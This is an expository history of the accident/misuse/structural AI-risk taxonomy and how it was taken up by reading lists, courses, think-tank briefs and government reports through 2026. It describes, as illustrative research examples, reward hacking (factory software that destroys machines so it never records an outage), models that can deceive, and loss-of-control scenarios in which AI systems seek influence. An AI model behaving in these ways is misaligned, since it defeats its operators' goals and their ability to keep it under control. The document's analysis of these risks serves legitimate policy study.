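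Niel Bowerman's *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also omits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. It gives Dafoe's essay three stars, the highest priority, and its further reading includes a syllabus by Zwetsloot and a reading list by Dafoe.

The list contains readings on all three kinds of risk, but under other headings. Stuart Russell's book and the 2016 paper on accidents are in a section on AI safety. The report on malicious use is under AI policy, along with a RAND study of AI and nuclear war and an OpenAI paper on why companies need to cooperate on safety. Bowerman was advising people on what work to do, and the useful distinction for them was between technical and policy jobs. A structural risk might need both kinds of work, so the split would have been an awkward way to arrange his list.

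In all these cases, newcomers read the essay where they might have read the article. Both explain the split, but the essay does so within an argument about existential risk, the main concern of most of these readers. Students who learned the split from the essay also learned its changed definition of accident, and few would have known that the 2019 definition was different.

### The Cambridge courses

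AGI Safety Fundamentals had the largest audience. Cambridge's effective altruism group began running this online programme in 2021 with a course on alignment. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), the October announcement of the next round, reported around 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest cohort. Participants met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half each week.

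Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, put governance in the last of its weekly readings. He told students to start with Dafoe's essay and allowed 25 minutes for it. He also assigned Jesse Clifton on why powerful AI systems and their owners might fail to cooperate, Luke Muehlhauser on the governance work Open Philanthropy had funded, and most of an article in which Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing them at random, with some chance of drawing a catastrophic one. He did not assign the Lawfare article. Clifton's text went furthest into structural questions, since a failure to cooperate can hurt parties who all mean well.

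The course relied entirely on texts of this sort. The organiser of RAISE, an earlier project that had tried and failed to write its own teaching materials, thought this was why Ngo's course was succeeding. Ngo replied that he had followed the format of other university programmes and hadn't had time to write much himself. As a result, students mostly learned the categories used by the authors he assigned, whether or not he liked those categories himself.

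In the 2022 edition of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo explained in a note that "accident" in Dafoe's essay includes the risks from misalignment that had occupied most of the course. He rarely used the word because he thought "deliberate" misbehaviour by an AI system was quite different from a standard accident. By that edition, governance shared its week with mathematical research on agents and career advice, and had two core readings instead of four.

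Even so, one of that week's discussion prompts was "How worried are you about misuse vs structural vs accident risk?" This counts as full use because it names all three categories, but it was one of six questions in the seventh week of readings. It also presents the three as rival worries. Dafoe had argued that structural risks can make other catastrophes more likely, so a student who had read the essay closely might have found the question hard to answer. Ngo's note shows that a teacher could assign the split without adopting its vocabulary, which is a reason for caution about the other lists too.

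Local groups copied the pattern. Columbia University's student effective altruism group, CUEA, ran four weeks of readings followed by a project, using a syllabus from 2022 or later. Dafoe's essay was required in the fourth week, alongside an article on China's new AI rules. The readings by Clifton and Muehlhauser had become optional, as had the entire curriculum of a separate Cambridge course on governance.

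That governance course was the obvious place to teach the split at length. Its first curriculum was released on 29 November 2021 with an announcement, *AI Governance Course*, which described a planned 11-week online programme with eight weeks of readings, a final project and two to four hours' work a week. Its organisers wanted a broad introduction that many people could take at once, which they thought the field lacked. They later deleted the outline from the announcement because it was out of date, so the announcement no longer shows whether the first version included the Lawfare article. The alignment course is a poor guide on this point, since it spent only a week on governance.

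In his February 2022 talk, *How could AI governance go wrong*, Belfield taught the split to the same Cambridge group more directly than any of these reading lists did. He began with three pictures: paper clips for accident, some "very bad men" for misuse and a nuclear war for structure. The paper clips refer to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes them at the expense of everything else.

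Pictures like these are easy to remember, but beginners learned from the first one to associate accidents with a powerful machine that has the wrong goal. Belfield also gave a much more ordinary example of an accident, the algorithm that awarded A-level grades to British school-leavers in 2020. A grading formula has no goals of its own. It can also treat a pupil unfairly while doing exactly what its designers intended, and that wouldn't be an accident under the 2019 definition.

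### The 2023 edition

By 2023 the governance course, then run by the British non-profit BlueDot Impact, was no longer organised around the split. According to its *AI Governance (2023)*, students spent one unit on machine learning, one on catastrophic risks and one on why safety is difficult. Four units on policy responses followed, covering standards and regulation, non-proliferation, international agreements and a mix of other proposals. The last unit before the projects covered career advice.

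The course overview mentions three catastrophic dangers: powerful AI systems that conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wars that AI makes worse. A reader who knows the split can match them to misalignment, misuse and structure. But they are examples of what might happen, and a war that AI makes worse could just as well begin with a dictator's deliberate attack, which would be misuse.

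*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's copy of the weekly readings, includes neither the Lawfare article nor Dafoe's 2020 essay. It does include other work by Dafoe and Zwetsloot, who wrote the article. Dafoe's 2018 agenda is in the week on additional proposals, and Zwetsloot's piece about competing for technical talent is in the week on non-proliferation.

The week on catastrophic risks opened with *Overview of AI risk exacerbation*, written by the course's organiser, BlueDot Impact. It describes how AI could worsen existing dangers, and lists bioterrorism, disinformation that damages institutions, misuse of concentrated power, nuclear and conventional war, other failures of coordination, and unknown risks. Other readings in the course dealt with more novel dangers from AI. BlueDot acknowledged that the overview drew heavily on Dafoe's essay and on a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks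 and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco.

The course still covered Dafoe's material after it dropped his categories. Bioterrorism and the misuse of power are clearly misuse, and failures of coordination are close to what he meant by structure. But dividing dangers into old and new doesn't lead students to ask, as his split does, whether a single person or company could have prevented the harm.

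The governance course also adopted a newer classification, adding to its audio readings a summary by Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika, who group catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI race, organisational risk and rogue AIs. Malicious use is a narrower name for misuse, and rogue AIs are misaligned ones. The other two concern the conditions in which people build AI. A race puts outside pressure on developers, and organisational risk covers weaknesses inside a company, such as Uber's poor safety culture. This scheme arguably gives structure more room than the three-way split did, though it doesn't use the word "structure".

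The organisers almost certainly knew of the split, since Belfield advised them on the 2023 course, as did Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked in 2019. They more likely dropped it because BlueDot was preparing people for policy work and arranged the course by what governments might do. The split is of limited help with that, because two risks of the same kind may need quite different laws, and one law may reduce all three kinds.

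Two of the policy units dealt with relations between states. One covered how a cautious group of countries might stay ahead of the rest through chip export controls, better information security and immigration policy. The other covered treaties, including ways to verify compliance without exposing countries' secrets. The treaty unit resembles what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended, but arms control specialists had been asking for the same things for decades, so it may not have come from their article.

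BlueDot advertised more than 2,000 alumni on its page for the 2024 rounds, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*. That total combines several courses and every edition since the beginning, so it doesn't show how many people learned the split. By then BlueDot was looking for policymakers and policy researchers, and its first testimonial came from Matthew Bradbury, a former economist who had become a senior AI risk analyst in the British government. He called the course the first step in his career in AI safety.

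## Which reports written for governments used it?

In June 2019, Jeffrey Ding spoke of accidents and "emergent effects" in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Five months later he taught the three-way split to doctoral students at Oxford. Dafoe had called his third kind of risk "emergent" in the 2018 agenda, so Ding may have had his colleague's scheme in mind. But people in Washington were already using the phrase. In May 2018 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had written that it was reasonable to expect "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage" from complex and opaque new technologies. If sabotage counts as misuse, Danzig's list corresponds to the three-way split, and it predates the Lawfare article by more than eight months.

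Danzig's sentence reached another official body in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent to the National Security Commission on AI that September. Three more pieces of outside advice followed within a year. In January 2021, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to a House of Lords committee for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In June, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) advised the British government in *Future Proof*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. In July, CSET published *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner's (2021) advice to American policymakers.

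| Advice from | Written for | Use of the split | Source credited for the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | US commission on AI and security | None (a list of five dangers) | None |
| Ord and colleagues | British government | Full use | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
| Avin and colleagues | House of Lords committee | None | The Cambridge centre's own research |
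| Arnold and Toner | American policymakers | Partial use | DeepMind's safety researchers |

### The comment to the American commission

The three organisations urged the commissioners to balance the pursuit of military advantage against five dangers: international arms races, unintentional escalation, weapons proliferation, harmful accidents and malicious use by people outside governments. The last two match the accident and misuse categories, and arms races and escalation are what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. But the organisations didn't group arms races and escalation under one name, and none of their footnotes cites the Lawfare article.

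They had found the same material elsewhere. They cited a 2018 RAND study for the danger that AI might undermine confidence in second-strike forces, and a Brookings Institution essay for the point that a rival's AI is harder to assess than its tanks or aircraft. For the risk that developers will race and release systems too early, they cited a mathematical model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published at Oxford in 2013. They also mentioned a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A policy writer in 2020 could therefore describe most of the structural dangers in the Lawfare article without having read it.

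The organisations' recommendations were more specific than those of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The commission had called it an ethical imperative to field safe and reliable AI systems faster. The organisations worried that incentives inside the military would favour speed over safety, and asked the Defense Department to reward people who look for faults and hold accountable those who undermine trustworthy use. They wanted more emergency lines between American officials and their counterparts in rival countries, and human oversight of any AI system that controls nuclear weapons. They also asked the department to write down and justify a use for each new system before building it, partly because a foreign government might feel threatened by it and adopt a more aggressive posture.

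These are remedies for structural risk, but they are not called that. Because the term is missing, the list of five presents arms races and accidents as separate items, even though the organisations argued that competition leads to premature deployment and so to accidents.

### *Future Proof*

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published its report on 2 June 2021, when the British government was preparing an AI strategy and a spending review after the first year of Covid-19. The report covers biological threats and AI, which its writers thought policymakers neglected compared with climate change and nuclear weapons. They rated the government's attention to AI "amber", meaning that some policy existed but not much.

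They divided the extreme risks from AI into misuse, accident and structural risks, and cited the 2019 Lawfare article in a footnote. Their definitions of misuse and accident closely follow the article's, as do their examples, including the self-driving car that crashes.

The third category changed more. Ord and colleagues wrote that structural risks "will likely appear in the longer term" and come from AI's effects on political, social and economic structures and incentives. As examples, they said AI might lock in old patterns of discrimination, cause rapid and widespread unemployment, or concentrate power in a few companies and states. Their version covers how AI changes society but leaves out the other half of the structural perspective, which is how competition and weak institutions shape the way people build AI. It also omits nuclear deterrence and cyber operations. The resulting category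 is close to the leftover class of social effects that Karnofsky had set aside in 2016.

The examples also fit poorly with the report's subject, extreme risk. *Future Proof* uses the term for either a permanent loss of humanity's potential or a global catastrophe, and mentions a tenth of the world's population as a common threshold for the latter. A car crash is far smaller than that. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose everyday examples for readers who wanted to understand AI risk in general, but *Future Proof* used them to introduce dangers on the scale of a world war. The nuclear example would have suited that purpose better.

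The report's five recommendations on AI do not follow the split:

- a government capacity to track progress in AI, at £600,000 a year
- a scheme to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, at £1.5 million a year
- a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which Britain would then promote abroad
- stress-testing of computer and AI systems throughout their lives, at £200,000 a year
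- a new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons, because the existing one demanded almost human-level understanding and no system in development could meet it

The split helped the report explain why AI was dangerous, but it had little visible effect on the recommendations. Stress-testing addresses both accidents and misuse, since it finds faults before they cause harm and before an enemy can exploit them. The nuclear commitment rests on the danger of an accidental launch, but the report also recommended that Britain publicly renounce cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of other states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That proposal addresses structure as the 2019 article described it, because it would ease a fear that could push a careful government into escalation. For discrimination, unemployment and concentrated power, the report's own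 examples of structural risk, the recommendations offer little beyond better monitoring.

The report by Ord and colleagues is the clearest case of advice to a government that used the full split, and it came from the circle in which the split began. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed its AI chapter. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked Leung for help with their article, and Anderljung had compiled the Oxford reading list of 2020. Haydn Belfield, who presented the split to Cambridge students in 2022, was also among the eleven people credited with the report.

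### Evidence to the House of Lords

About four months earlier, Whittlestone had also signed the Cambridge centre's evidence, which does not contain the split. The Lords had asked a much broader question, how a government should understand extreme risks of every kind. Avin and colleagues proposed analysing each risk in three parts: the critical system under threat, such as agriculture or the human body; the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world; and the way people fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, these would be infected people's bodies, the transport networks that carry the disease, and the failure to identify it in time.

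This scheme does not classify risks by intent. A virus released by terrorists and one leaked from a laboratory could threaten the same system and spread in the same way, so their analysis would be nearly identical, whereas a scheme of accident and misuse would separate them. Classifying risks without regard to intent helps a government prepare for a disaster whatever its cause, but is less useful for stopping a particular group from starting one.

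Avin and colleagues came closer to the structural perspective than *Future Proof* did. They thought it dangerously simplistic to look at hazards one at a time, and wrote that a systemic approach would reveal "both emergent and structural risks". For new technologies, they advised asking whether competition or conflicting incentives make it more likely that someone will deploy a harmful or unsafe system, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also asked policymakers to consider. Avin and colleagues supported the point with earlier work from their own centre at Cambridge and did not cite the Lawfare article. They used "structural" as an ordinary adjective, not as a category alongside accident and misuse, and applied the idea to earthquakes and climate change as readily as to machines.

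### CSET on accidents

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner wrote their brief for the think tank where Zwetsloot had been a fellow when his article appeared. Near the beginning they mentioned intentional misuse, such as attacks by drone swarms and governments using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. They called these risks real, then turned to unintended disasters. They sorted these by how a system fails, using a framework from Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team.

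In a failure of robustness, a system malfunctions because it receives abnormal or unexpected inputs. A common cause is "distributional shift", a systematic difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Arnold and Toner illustrated each kind of failure with invented but plausible stories, most based on real incidents. In one, a phone app for detecting skin cancer, trained mainly on northern European data, misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die before researchers notice. In another, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

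In a failure of specification, a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers or operators intended. In the invented case, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software sends instructions that melt the factory's six lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million. With no chips to package, the line never starts, so it can't have an outage. Engineers call this "reward hacking", and researchers have often seen simpler versions of it in the laboratory.

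In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running. Arnold and Toner imagined software that distributes New York's ambulances among hospitals. On New Year's Day, it starts sending nearly all of them to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do not intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well.

These distinctions are more useful to a regulator than the Lawfare article's single category of accident, since each kind of failure calls for a different test. But they don't clearly separate accidents from misuse. In one of the robustness stories, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system and paint patterns on school buses so that the system classifies them as enemy vehicles. This is an accident under the 2019 definition because the system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, even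 though the insurgents planned the deception.

The brief lists structure, in the form of competitive pressure, as one of five conditions that make accidents more likely. The others are complex systems with many interdependent parts, systems that run too fast for a person to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. Its example of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing rushed the plane's development and testing to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. An endnote quotes Bob Work on the pressure to match an adversary's autonomous weapons, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also quoted him on this worry.

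The brief counts as partial use because it names accident and misuse but treats competition as a cause of accidents, as most writers had before 2019. A brief on accidents can leave out other categories without implying that they are unimportant. But an official who read only this one would learn that AI does harm through misuse or failure, and not that it can do harm when every system works and nobody misuses it. The missile story comes closest, since the danger depends on two governments having to react within seconds, but it begins with a malfunction.

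Arnold and Toner asked American policymakers for four things:

- a way to share information about accidents and near misses, modelled partly on the government's aviation database, with protection for companies' secrets or even compulsory disclosure
- more money for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI
- standards and tests, including a national testbed on which public and private developers could try out their systems
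- cooperation with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same accident risks

The third request could also reduce competitive pressure, because a company loses less by testing carefully if its rivals must do the same. Arnold and Toner gave a different reason for it, which was that no accepted definition of safe AI existed.

### What Toner said six months later

Toner knew the three-way split well. In January 2022, Corr interviewed her by email for the Journal of Political Risk (*The Risks of AI*, Corr 2022) and asked about the national security risks and benefits of AI. She called this a huge question and answered the part about risks by dividing them into accidents, misuse and structural changes, crediting Zwetsloot and Dafoe. She admitted that the answer was fairly abstract, but saw no way to list specific risks without first choosing an application, a period and a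 set of actors.

Toner used the full split in the interview, though the brief she co-wrote had used only part of it. An interviewer who asks about everything needs a short answer that leaves out nothing large, while a brief that ends in requests to Congress has to focus on a problem of manageable size. Counting documents that use the split will therefore miss people who knew it but had no reason to use it. Toner also co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use, so by then she had written separately about two of the three categories.

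Her definitions also differ slightly from the originals. She limited misuse to the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, while the Lawfare article had included any unethical use. She described structural changes as the ways progress in AI shapes the systems around it, which is again only half of the 2019 idea. Corr then asked about unintended outcomes, AI armies and safe design, but not about structure. Late in the interview, Toner returned to competition without using the word, saying that companies and armies gain nothing by fielding a system full of faults before their rivals do. The interview reached people interested in policy but was not advice to a government. The same is true of a 2022 HSToday article that put misuse and accidents in one category beside structural risks.

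### From categories to stages

By August 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a different scheme, set out in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its writers again included Whittlestone, along with Shahar Avin, who had led the evidence to the Lords. They thought disagreement among experts over which risks mattered most was confusing officials, when the British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety.

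They sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life when they arise. Design, training and testing bring privacy threats, weak security, environmental costs, and dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Deployment and use bring accidents, malicious use, and errors that are harmless in advertising but serious in public services. Longer-term deployment and diffusion bring harm that occurs "not because a specific AI system is misused or fails" but because AI changes incentives, options or the balance of power. They listed five such structural effects, on employment, discrimination, public debate, relations between states, and the concentration of wealth and power.

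The three older categories remain within the second and third stages. For the types of accident, the paper cites the CSET brief and repeats its three kinds of failure almost word for word. The stages also show when someone can act, which categories based on cause do not. If a developer discovers before release that its model can deceive people, it can deal with the problem once. Otherwise, the authorities would face many separate abuses of it. This supports the paper's main argument, that rules for particular sectors such as healthcare are not enough for general-purpose systems and that governments also need to intervene earlier.

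The division into stages handles structural risks least well. A race between companies affects decisions long before a system has spread through society, as Uber's preparations for its demonstration ride suggest. Janjeva and colleagues knew this. They described a "race to the bottom" between companies as an obstacle to good policy, and wrote that states in an arms race may take larger risks with safety. But the company race appears in an introductory list and the arms race in the last stage, so an official who used the framework as a checklist would not find competition under design and training. Janjeva and colleagues did warn that some risks cut across their stages. Their recommendations deal with incentives more directly than those of *Future Proof*, and include licensing and legal liability for developers, along with a ban on autonomous agents in functions such as power supply and the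 nuclear deterrent.

### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET also changed its approach. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) started from incidents that had already happened. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection based largely on news reports, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. CSET had earlier annotated over 200 incidents, looking for the chain of events that led from the use of a system to the harm. Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms in these chains, then checked them against a new random sample of 200 incidents.

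Three mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, the developer builds a system to do damage, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people. In misuse, only the user means harm. In attacks, an outsider makes the system misbehave, as the insurgents did in the 2021 brief. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI system, failures of the people supervising it, and "integration harm", which happens when a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it.

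The divisions within misuse and accident are useful because each directs a remedy at a different person. A government can ban an app that exists only to abuse people, but it can't sensibly ban every model that might write a fraudulent email, and safeguards strict enough to prevent all such emails would also block honest ones. Separating the machine's errors from its supervisor's is equally practical. In one British case, voice recognition software marked 97 percent of the recordings from an English test as suspicious over three years. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government used the results to cancel people's visas. A better algorithm would have helped, and so would reviewers who questioned why the software flagged nearly everyone.

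Hoffmann's examples show that integration harm differs from structural risk, although it also involves no malfunction or misuse. Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected customers, which left employees with unpredictable hours and incomes. The case is not clearly structural on the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, because one agent, Starbucks, could have reduced the harm by changing the software. Under Dafoe's 2020 definition it would be an accident, because the company could have foreseen the result.

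A better example of structure, listed among the failures of supervision, is NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its maker tells doctors to treat the score as one piece of information among several. But many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and patients in severe pain go without medicine. A more courageous doctor might help a few of these patients, but other doctors would still face the same pressure.

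The sample also gives some idea of proportions, which the earlier schemes could not. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism, and unintentional mechanisms outnumbered intentional ones. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built a harmful one. The figures describe what journalists report, and she expected integration harm to be undercounted because it is less spectacular than deliberate abuse. She also left out harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as energy use or the effect of AI companions on human relationships. This excludes much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. If better sensors slowly made a government doubt that its submarines could survive an attack, journalists would have no incident to report until a crisis began.

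## Did governments use it in their own documents?

Four official texts shaped much of the debate on AI policy between March 2021 and January 2023: the final report of an American security commission, the European Commission's draft AI law, Britain's national strategy and an American framework for managing AI risk. None of them divides risk into accident, misuse and structure, or into accident and misuse alone. Each institution arranged the subject around what it could act on.

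### The American commission

Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) for ways to advance AI for national security and defence, according to the mandate in NSCAI's *The Final Report*. The commissioners approved the report on 1 March 2021. According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, it has two parts, one on defending America and the other on winning the technology competition.

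NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) mostly covers the three kinds of risk in separate chapters. Hostile uses of AI by foreign powers come under "emerging threats". Failures of American systems come mainly under "justified confidence", the commission's term for knowing when a system deserves trust. Unintended escalation is in a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare. The chapter recommends that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it talk to Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis.

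The commissioners covered much of the ground in the Lawfare article, including its nuclear example, but they viewed competition differently. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that they framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described such competition as a source of danger, while the commission mostly treated it as a contest that the United States had to win, partly by fielding AI systems sooner. An official who followed both the chapter on escalation and the chapters on competition would sometimes have had to do opposite things. A category for structural risk might have made that conflict easier to see.

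The commissioners could easily have heard of the split. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists Robert Work as vice chair, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had quoted his remark about autonomous weapons. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, where Zwetsloot was a fellow.

### The European proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorts AI systems by the level of risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants or assess students, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main requirement is disclosure, and other systems face no new obligations.

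The European proposal classifies a system largely by its purpose, before anything has gone wrong, so the likely cause of a harm hardly matters. Belfield's example of an accident is the algorithm that awarded British A-level grades in 2020. Anyone using the three-way split must decide whether the algorithm behaved in an unintended way, whereas under the European proposal a grading system is high-risk because it affects a student's education. Its maker has the same duties whether the danger is a bug, a cheating school or pressure to cut costs.

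The proposal does use the word "misuse", in the legal term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The proposal requires makers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such use in advance. The term comes from product safety law, and the EU's 2006 machinery directive has a very similar one.

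Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "misuse" to mean unethical use, but the European term requires no bad intent. A nurse who assesses a child with software tested only on adults may mean well and still commit a foreseeable misuse. Under Dafoe's 2020 definitions this would be an accident, since the developers could have foreseen the harm. A lawyer and an AI governance researcher who agreed that "misuse" was a problem might therefore have been thinking of different people.

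The proposal does not name structural risk, and it exempts systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. That exemption leaves out the strategic dangers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought best illustrated their point. Yet the proposal is close to what they recommended for domestic structural pressure. If every company selling a high-risk system in Europe must test it, a careful company loses less by testing. The main reason the European Commission gave for common rules, however, was to keep member states from splitting the single market with their own laws.

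### The British strategy and the American framework

Britain's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, is a ten-year plan for investing in AI, spreading its benefits across the economy and governing it. It does not classify risks, but it promises to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which was unusual for a government at the time, and to monitor progress in AI more closely. Ord and colleagues had asked for such monitoring three months earlier, in the report that used the full three-way split. The strategy shares some of that report's concerns, though officials may not have taken them from it.

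The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in March and August 2022 and the first version in January 2023. The framework, which is voluntary, groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. "People" includes individuals, groups and whole societies, and "ecosystems" includes supply chains, the global financial system and the environment.

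Alongside the harms, the document lists the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. The first draft divided them into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The final version has seven, including that a system should be valid and reliable, safe, and secure and resilient. Accidents are mostly failures of validity, reliability or safety, and some kinds of misuse come under security and resilience.

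Structural risk fits this framework poorly. NIST wrote for an organisation that wants to manage the risks of its own systems, and a structural risk in the 2019 sense barely changes when a single organisation behaves better. NIST did recognise that risks can emerge from the interplay of technical and social factors, including how a system interacts with other AI systems and who operates it. But a bank that follows the framework can do little if, for example, its competitors have bought the same trading software.

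### The paper for the 2023 summit

British civil servants prepared a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, for the international AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023. The paper, which does not represent official policy, groups individual risks under three headings of its own: societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. Societal harms are the degradation of the information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. The two groups differ partly by intent, so false content counts as misuse when someone spreads it on purpose and as a societal harm when AI systems produce it or people pass it on by mistake.

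The third heading is much narrower than accident, covering only the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, perhaps permanently. Ordinary failures, such as a system that breaks down in conditions unlike its training data, come earlier, among the "cross cutting risk factors", which can make many different risks worse.

Most of the structural material is among these factors too. The writers compared unsafe AI to carbon emissions, since the company that causes the harm doesn't bear its full cost. They described a possible "race to the bottom" in which developers might avoid strict safety commitments for fear of falling behind. They also included market concentration among the factors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe first described the structural perspective as a way of looking at risks of any kind, and this arrangement is closer to that than a third category would be.

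Another structural argument appears under loss of control, which the writers thought could happen in two ways. AI systems could actively seek influence, or people could hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective than human judgement, until taking back control becomes too costly. The writers thought the second could happen without any developer intending it, and again compared it to climate change. No single firm could stop it by keeping its human managers, so it meets the 2019 test for a structural cause.

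The paper's 279 notes do not cite the Lawfare article. They do cite Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, for the claim that a developer acting alone may find it hard to commit to safety. They also cite several papers Dafoe co-wrote, and a note on bias cites Janjeva and colleagues' section on structural effects. The writers evidently knew some of the same literature, including Dafoe's work on competition, but they cite nobody for the three headings.

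### The UN research brief

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a longer study of AI risks that October. A short version, *AI Risks Taxonomy* by Ioana Puscas, divided the risks into two clusters of three. She aimed to prepare for confidence-building measures, the steps states take to reduce mistrust of one another.

The first cluster concerns the technology. Safety risks are unintended failures, almost the same as the 2019 category of accident risk. Cybersecurity risks are attacks on AI systems. Human-machine interaction risks arise when people trust a system too much or too little. Puscas's example was the US Army's Patriot missile system, which was involved in friendly-fire incidents in the early 2000s. Its operators trusted it too much and its interfaces were poorly designed, though the system did not technically fail.

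The second cluster concerns global security and consists of miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Proliferation is partly about misuse, since AI could help people make toxic molecules or malicious code. Miscalculation and escalation are close to the structural examples in the Lawfare article. Puscas distinguished accidental escalation, such as through incorrect use of a weapon, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes a step that it considers harmless but its adversary finds unacceptable. The outbreak of war in 1914, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it, is an example of inadvertent escalation. Puscas also wrote that AI can create new perceptions of threat and so speed up the deployment of AI weapons, which is how structure affects AI in the 2019 scheme.

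Puscas's brief covers nearly everything in the Lawfare article but groups it differently. It cites almost no other work, so the lack of a citation to the article is weak evidence that she hadn't read it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest match is in a series of reports that governments requested at Bletchley Park. Independent scientists write them under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had also helped review the British discussion paper. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominate an expert panel, and Britain provides much of the secretariat, but the writers have full discretion and the text does not represent any government's view.

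*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), the first in the series, divides the risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Later editions kept these groups but changed which risks they included.

| Source | Deliberate harm | Systems that go wrong | Third group | Place of competition between developers |
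|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Accident | Structure | Inside the third group |
| UK government, 2023 | Misuse | Loss of control | Societal harms | A cross-cutting risk factor |
| Interim report, 2024 | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | A cross-cutting risk factor |
| Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | An obstacle to managing risk |
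| Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | An obstacle to managing risk |

### What counts as a malfunction

Bengio and colleagues defined malfunctions as cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", which is very close to the 2019 definition of accident. They divided malfunctions into reliability and loss of control. Reliability covers everyday failures, such as a system that invents legal precedents or gives harmful medical advice. Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The examples in the Lawfare article were all reliability failures.

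The malfunctions group had been broader in earlier editions. In the interim report it included products whose abilities users misunderstand because of misleading advertising, an odd fit because such a product may work exactly as built. The 2024 and 2025 editions also counted bias as a malfunction, although the British civil servants had classed it as a societal harm a few months earlier. The 2026 edition covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mentioned accidental bias only once, as a problem that a single company could deal with.

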